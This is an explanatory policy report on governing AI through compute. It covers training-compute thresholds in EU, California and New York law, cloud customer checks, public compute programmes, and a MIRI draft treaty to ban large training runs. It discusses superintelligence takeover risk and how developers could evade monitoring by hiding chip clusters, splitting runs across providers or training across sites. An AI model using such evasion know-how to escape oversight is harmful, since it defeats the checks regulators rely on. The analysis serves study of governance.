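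Current AI systems do not seem to speed up AI research enough for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from models that score about 16 points higher than those of early 2025. That is 9% per point, and the staff probably overestimated the gain. The gain per point does seem to be rising, so a shortage that began in a few years might have less effect than one that began now.

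### Would progress jump when a limit ended?

According to the overhang argument, holding back compute only delays progress, which then arrives all at once when the limit ends. In February 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman used it to argue for building powerful AI sooner, when there would be less unused compute available for a sudden advance. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which AI capability could jump when a limit on compute is lifted. In their model, capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of algorithms, whichever is lower. Suppose both start at 1. If a limit holds compute at 1 while algorithms improve to 10, capability stays at 1. If compute then rises to 10, capability jumps to 100. Without the better algorithms, it would have reached only 10.

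AI progress can jump sharply after a limit on compute only if something useful accumulates while the limit lasts, developers can use it quickly, and the limit ends suddenly. Few unused chips accumulate during an ordinary chip shortage or a cap on chip production, because buyers use nearly every chip they can get. Better methods can still accumulate, and Barnett rates that kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse.

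A cap on the size of training runs differs from a compute shortage because companies could keep buying chips to serve customers. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would be about 36 times as large (3.3³) after a three-year cap, and developers could then move much of it to training within weeks.

Even then, the jump might not take them beyond where they would have been without the cap. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen 125-fold in those three years. The cap would still have delayed the most capable models, but once it ended, society would have less time to adjust to each step. The stock of chips would also grow more slowly if companies could not use them for large training runs, and developers would miss discoveries that require large experiments. A government could reduce the danger further by raising the cap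 in stages.

No government has yet imposed and then lifted such a cap, so the evidence is indirect. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after an interruption and found no clear example. AI may differ because companies can copy software instantly and switch chips between tasks.

Recent AI history offers a weak hint of what a jump might look like. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, a few months before reasoning models gave developers a new way to use the compute they had. But their method for detecting accelerations had an average false-alarm rate of 38% in simulated data.

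## How do governments use compute in domestic AI policy?

At home, governments write safety laws that place extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Some also supply compute to researchers and companies that could not otherwise afford it. The safety thresholds count total operations, while the 12 million TPP limit in the US export rules measures speed. Developers may still train above the safety thresholds, whereas some treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

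### Which models do the laws cover?

The EU AI Act has two tiers for "general-purpose" models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally falls in the lower tier if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and adds the duties in the table. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

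| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
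| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; large developers publish a safety framework and register with the state | January 2027 |

In both states, a "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York, smaller developers above 10²⁶ operations must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as applying only to large developers. The revenue test exempts start-ups from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and had no product to sell.

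New York's RAISE Act first set different thresholds from California's. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version of March 2026 uses California's thresholds instead (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), so it no longer has a separate test for distilled models.

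The United States had a national compute threshold for little more than a year. A 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. Owners also had to report clusters with fast internal connections that were capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

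### Who does the counting?

Developers measure their own compute. One method the Commission accepts is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's top speed and its utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, shows how this works for one small training stage:

- 16 chips × 10,674 seconds × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.30 ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The largest model used an estimated 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP across all the stages, less than 5% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The developers used measured utilisation, which gave a total 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30% utilisation throughout. For a model close to the threshold, the choice of method could decide whether the extra duties apply. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was just above 10²⁵.

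The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities:

| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights merged into the model | Training the larger model used in distillation |
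| | Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. New York also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer, but its law has no comparable list for synthetic data or distillation.

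A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, the threshold would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that its lawyers have seen far smaller changes materially affect what a model can do.

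No government has an independent technical way to check the compute totals that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The European Commission has been able to demand access to models since 2 August 2026, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Their workload will grow if *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is right in forecasting that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them also passing 10²⁶.

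### Does training compute identify the right models?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter for which models need scrutiny. It is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million at 10²⁶.

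They accept that compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities and an even rougher one to its risks. They would therefore use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, then base most safety measures on test results. EU law similarly requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users.

Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training run, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and measuring every later version would have been a burden. This argument has since weakened. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it suggested that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as the initial run, so counting only the initial run would have missed roughly half the total.

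Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the thresholds are likely to fail. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Better data and training methods also let small models outperform large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many weights. Hooker worked at the time for Cohere, an AI developer that could face these rules, but anyone can check the model comparisons.

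She proposes a threshold that changes each year according to the models released, and a risk index that combines several measures. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, since governments mostly use them to trigger scrutiny. They also doubt that a threshold should always move in one direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they let ever smaller companies reach it.

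Existing thresholds also ignore the compute a model uses after release, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A model below a threshold might match one above it if it uses enough of this compute. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), doubts that this works for every model. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference compute might waste most of it, although newer reasoning models make better use of the extra compute. Counting inference compute toward a threshold would also be awkward, because the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

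### A test case: Kimi K2.5

A model can outperform another that used far more training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, below all three thresholds, while Grok 4 is above all three. Even GPT-4, a much weaker model from 2023, is above the EU threshold.

The Commission's wider definition might give a higher total for Kimi K2.5, because Epoch AI counts only the final training run. But reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would have to add 72% to Epoch AI's estimate to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on a better model's answers, the compute used to train that better model would not count.

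Hooker's criticism therefore fits this case well, but her moving threshold might not help. If it were based on compute, it would rise with the largest training runs and leave Kimi K2.5 even further below. Only an index that included the model's performance would be likely to cover the model.

Heim and Koessler can point out that Grok 4 had reached the same level six months earlier, so regulators could already have studied a model with similar abilities. However, the Kimi model's weights were public, which makes safeguards easier to remove. EU law has a partial remedy, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. But the Commission has to notice such a model itself, whereas the developer of a model above the threshold has to notify it.

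Testing can find what a compute threshold misses, but only late. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a test of K3's cyber abilities on 23 July. K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The EU threshold can warn officials earlier, which could give them months to prepare instead of days. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, and they must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.

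### Should cloud companies report their customers?

Checks on cloud customers could help governments find training runs that developers do not report. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers anonymously. The 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump rescinded the 2023 order a year later.

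California considered checks on American customers as well. Its SB 1047 would have required them only when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, according to *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 left the checks out. The export rule of November 2026 makes suppliers look into the customers of data centres abroad but does not create a general reporting duty for data centres in the United States.

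A high threshold would affect very few customers. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A cloud company already knows which customers spend that much, so the main benefit would be giving the government the same information.

A developer could avoid such a check by splitting the run between ten providers, each of which would see only 7 million H100-hours. To catch this, a government would have to lower the threshold and combine reports from different providers, which would expose many more ordinary customers. Checks on cloud companies would also not cover developers such as Google and xAI that train on their own hardware, so a government would need something like the 2023 duty to report large clusters for them.

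The privacy risk depends on what the government asks for. Heim and Koessler note that a provider can verify compute use without seeing a model's design or training data. But a customer's name and chip-hours do not show whether the customer is training one large model or running thousands of experiments. To find out, officials would need providers to ask about research plans that customers want to keep secret.

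A legal duty to ask customers what they were training would be a particular problem for competition, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to developers whose models compete with their own, and the answers would give them valuable information about rivals. Small cloud companies would also find compliance more expensive relative to their revenue, and customers who disliked the checks could rent from providers in countries without them. A narrow rule requiring cloud companies to send only names and chip-hours directly to a regulator would reduce most of these problems, but the regulator would learn less.

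### How much computing power do governments provide?

Governments outside the United States and China have a strong reason to want their own compute. Woodward and Rogoyski report that these two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They also report that after the June 2026 licence letter on Anthropic's models, the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

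Public programmes are still small, although governments have announced much larger ones. The EU plans up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe's largest public system at the end of 2025 was JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips that is also used for climate research and other science. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Its main system, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

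India subsidises the rental of chips that private companies own. By the end of 2025 it offered about 38,000 chips, but some were much weaker than others. In one of the largest known allocations, the start-up Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months to train an Indian language model.

The table compares these systems with xAI's Colossus as it stood in early 2025, treating every chip as an H100 at 40% utilisation.

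| System | AI chips | Share of Colossus | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's allocation, India | 4,096 | 2% | 2 years |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 3% | 18 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 12% | 4 months |
| Colossus, xAI | 200,000 | 100% | 15 days |

Even one completed gigafactory would have only half as many chips as Colossus had then, and xAI has since built a larger site.

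The US programme, the National AI Research Resource, has run as a pilot since January 2024 without a large cluster of its own. It gives researchers time on existing government supercomputers and on hardware that companies donate. By mid-2025 it had supported more than 400 projects. Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits, which at $2 an hour would buy about 10 million H100-hours, 4% of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

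Most of these programmes are not trying to match xAI. Isambard-AI could give 54 research groups 100 chips each, enough for many safety experiments or for adapting an existing model. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can realistically control where they run models and how they use them, but cannot keep up with the leaders in training. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can keep using it even if an American company withdraws access to a better one. But all three public systems in the table use Nvidia chips, so expanding or replacing those systems still depends on US export policy.

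## Could an international limit on AI development be enforced through chips?

An international limit on AI development would ban the largest training runs, whereas laws such as the EU AI Act put duties on the developers of large models but let them keep training. The limit would have to bind both the United States and China, because neither is likely to stop while the other continues, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Supporters of a limit think governments could get that proof by controlling chips.

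### What would a treaty ban?

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the research institute MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers can make it safe. They accept that this could take decades. They believe developers are not on course to control such a system, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

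| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored site |

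The limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute as the ban would allow, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

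The rule on chips is meant to make secret training slow. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s work on 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation:

- Speed: 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
- Time to reach 10²² FLOP: about 7 days.
- Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: about 2 years.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than that and bring it into a declared site. Big data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. Each country would update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

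The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that could later add members. Either country could veto decisions by the council's technical body. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with three other proposals whose limits would ban much less. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both allow training up to 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4. *A Narrow Path* would also limit a cluster's speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would limit it to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

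Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips into monitored sites, and finding chips that owners have hidden. They argue that finding hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

### Checking what monitored chips do

Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras. They could also measure a site's power use and network traffic from outside the chips, though they cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Software trained on such measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who were trying to deceive it.

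Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips. The chips could still run AI models for users but would be poor at training them. This is fairly simple, but it will become less useful as researchers find ways to train models with less communication between chips.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by rerunning parts of it. The developer would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it used. Inspectors would pick a stretch, repeat it on a cluster that both sides trust, and compare the result with the next saved weights. They would not need to repeat much. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches and inspectors reran 60 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But rerunning cannot reveal work that the developer never declared, so inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with the number of chips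 and the power they used.

Changes to the chips could automate some of this. In one design, thousands of small circuits spread across a chip each need a signed licence and stop working when it expires. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would equal only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. In another design, a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal speed.

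*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such tools by how close they are to being usable. The table shows some of its ratings.

| Tool | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Needs many staff and cannot be continuous |
| Power measurement | Usable now, for rough detection | Cannot identify AI training by itself |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Usable now with honest operators | Untested against deception |
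| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term | Shows where a chip is, not what it does |
| Proof that a declared training run took place | Needs research | No method is yet both efficient and provably secure |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Existing counters were designed for debugging |
| Licences and off-switches on the chip | Needs research | New chips would take years to replace old ones |
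| Training that starts only when several governments sign | Speculative | No prototype exists |

The paper concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

Scher and colleagues would not wait that long. They would start with inspectors on site and switch off any chips that nobody could check well enough. Koopmanschap and Barten also regard switching off as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. A treaty would therefore still be possible with immature tools, but more chips would have to be switched off. Those chips could not serve customers, and governments are less likely to sign a treaty that shuts down services people already use.

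Inspectors would also have many sites to cover. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Many of these have no AI chips, but the estimate leaves out much smaller clusters that the MIRI draft would cover, since 16 H100s need only about 0.024 MW. The draft would therefore let the technical body order countries to gather their chips in fewer places.

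### Tracking new chips

New chips are the easiest to monitor, because so few companies can make them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the processor and memory factories to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China would have to let inspectors into the plants that make Huawei's chips, and the United States would have to accept inspections of TSMC's plants in Arizona.

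The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead, but both the United States and China would have to approve each sale of machines. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that bought machines and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer.

If tracking works, nobody could add to a hidden stock of chips after the treaty begins, so inspectors would need to search thoroughly only at the start. The hidden chips would also become a shrinking share of the world's total, but Scher and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips however many others exist.

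### Can inspectors find hidden chips?

Epoch AI has located sites holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 15%. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments with access to sales records, electricity bills and spies could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten note that most of the other chips have a known owner, even where their location is not public.

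Satellites can find the largest sites. In one study, software that examined satellite images identified every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, though at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip estimated for Colossus, the figure would be about 6,700. They warn that the 10 MW detection threshold comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

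Smaller sites are harder to recognise because their cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. There are also many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, while millions of ordinary businesses draw about as much power as a site with 100 H100s. They think inspectors could not rule out an actively concealed site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

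How much this matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the threshold of each proposed ban, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

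Inspectors could rely largely on satellites to enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site would need around 100,000 chips to break it within a year. But that ban would allow training runs larger than any known so far. MIRI's lower limit would stop such runs, but a site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to identify, could break it in a month. Inspectors would have to depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and surprise visits. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find.

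A hidden training run just above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a violation but would probably not be dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with more compute than that, has been public since 2024. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a margin for better methods. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about four years. Hidden chips would become a serious danger only if developers learned to do much more with each one.

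### Is the option disappearing?

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that governments are losing the ability to limit AI development and should act before they are sure they want a limit. He describes three trends that could make a limit unenforceable.

The first is the spread of hardware. Smuggled chips leave few records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. States that expect a ban may also stockpile chips.

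Developers are also learning to train one model across distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. These models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can produce models that match the best ones. The MIRI draft would limit the memory of an unmonitored cluster to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, to prevent such training. Each site usually has to hold a copy of the model, so the cap limits the size of model that small sites could train together.

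Better algorithms are the most serious of the three trends. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training. If the compute needed for its level of capability falls threefold a year, an equally capable model could fit under the 10²⁴ limit about 1.6 years later (ln 5.8 ÷ ln 3), in the second half of 2027. If it falls tenfold a year, this would take about nine months. Treaty members could lower the limit in response, but smaller hidden sites could then exceed it. Barnett expects that control through compute would eventually become infeasible, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

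For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. The restrictions would cover methods that make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, methods for splitting training across sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

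Restricting research into better training methods is the weakest part of the plan. The same paper estimates that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Developing a better method may need only a few people and some small experiments, so inspectors would have less to look for than in a nuclear programme, which needs rare materials. The United States would also face a constitutional problem. In 1979 its government tried to stop a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violated free speech. However, if the most important improvements still help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past ones, a ban on large training runs would itself slow the discovery of better methods.

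Barnett's own recommendations are much milder than a ban. He wants governments to locate existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips in large data centres instead. He admits that nobody can say when the point of no return will come. A warning with no date could be used to justify acting at any time, but this matters less here because the steps are inexpensive, and several would also help enforce export controls. Renting would, however, leave smaller countries dependent on foreign providers that could cut them off.

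### Why limit training instead of use?

Barnett thinks governments must act before a dangerous model exists, because it would be far harder to control afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during normal training, and no known method can prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would therefore have to watch every cluster large enough to run it.

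A model that could do AI research would be especially difficult to contain. Running it could produce better training methods without breaking any limit on training, even if human researchers were restricted.

The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research. That judgement is becoming less reliable. OpenAI, for example, now uses AI for far more of the coding in its research. If current models can already help a secret project, inspectors would have to find out what people ask those models to do, which is much more intrusive than measuring a data centre's network traffic.

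### Power, privacy and lost benefits

Critics fear that such a treaty would give a few governments too much power. The United States and China would decide together who may train a model and who may buy chips, and countries outside the treaty would be denied both chips and the machines to make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that countries that import chips are likely to resist remote off-switches, since these would mainly strengthen the countries that make the chips. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

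Mueller's objection would be strongest if training no longer needed large clusters of specialised chips. Training currently needs them, so a treaty could exempt most computers. Even so, governments could misuse registers of chips and lists of researchers, particularly in countries without independent courts.

Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they argue, a private company could build a superintelligence that obeyed perhaps one to ten people. This argument is weaker if such a system is decades away, because people would live with the extra surveillance for years before getting anything in return.

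They also concede that a ban would give up useful AI and impose losses on companies and investors. Existing models and specialised systems would still provide some of the benefit, and chip factories could keep operating. But developers could not legally train even a new general model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and data centres built for much larger models would lose part of their purpose. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is far below 10% could reasonably decide that a ban isn't worth these losses.

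### What if a country leaves?

Inspections can reveal secret training, but they cannot stop a government that openly abandons the treaty. A developer with a million previously monitored H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 15 days. Economic sanctions would probably take longer than that to have any effect.

Scher and colleagues would limit this danger by letting the council cap yearly chip production and by gathering chips in sites that other countries could disable if necessary. They also consider destroying the world's AI chips and factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to start again, but they reject this because it would take away the benefits of existing AI. Barnett writes that, in extreme cases, governments might have to use military force against a violator. He expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own developers would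 also be worried enough to enforce the treaty. That is plausible at the start, but the treaty may have to last for decades, and one government could stop worrying before the other did.

The United States or China could also weaken the treaty without leaving it, by rejecting tighter limits on training and chips. If better algorithms leaked, the technical body would need to lower those limits. Its director could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

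Supporters of such a limit point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of certain missile plants for up to 13 years. But counting missiles is easier than policing chips, because missiles have no commercial use and inspectors did not need to track how each one was used from hour to hour.

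### What have the United States and China agreed?

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that no government was ready to sign their treaty. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, had recently signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with sharing information and other steps to build confidence.

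In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that it would cover risks as well as benefits. The White House said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

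On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

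Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither account, as Rediff reports them, mentions a limit on training, a shared register of chips or inspections of data centres. Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but he was describing American policy towards a rival, not a limit both countries would accept.

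That policy conflicts with the MIRI draft, under which the United States would normally let China buy chips for monitored sites. The United States would have to give up much of the advantage it now seeks through export controls, and China would have to let American inspectors into data centres that it tries to supply with chips without needing American approval. A smaller first step would be for each government to tell the other where its largest data centres are, as Barnett suggests. This would reveal little, because satellites can already find most of these sites.

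The two policies do share some tools. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the United States could use its export controls to test the inspections and location checks that a later agreement would need. But a data centre in Malaysia that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to let American inspectors in, while a Chinese military data centre running on Huawei's chips has no such reason.
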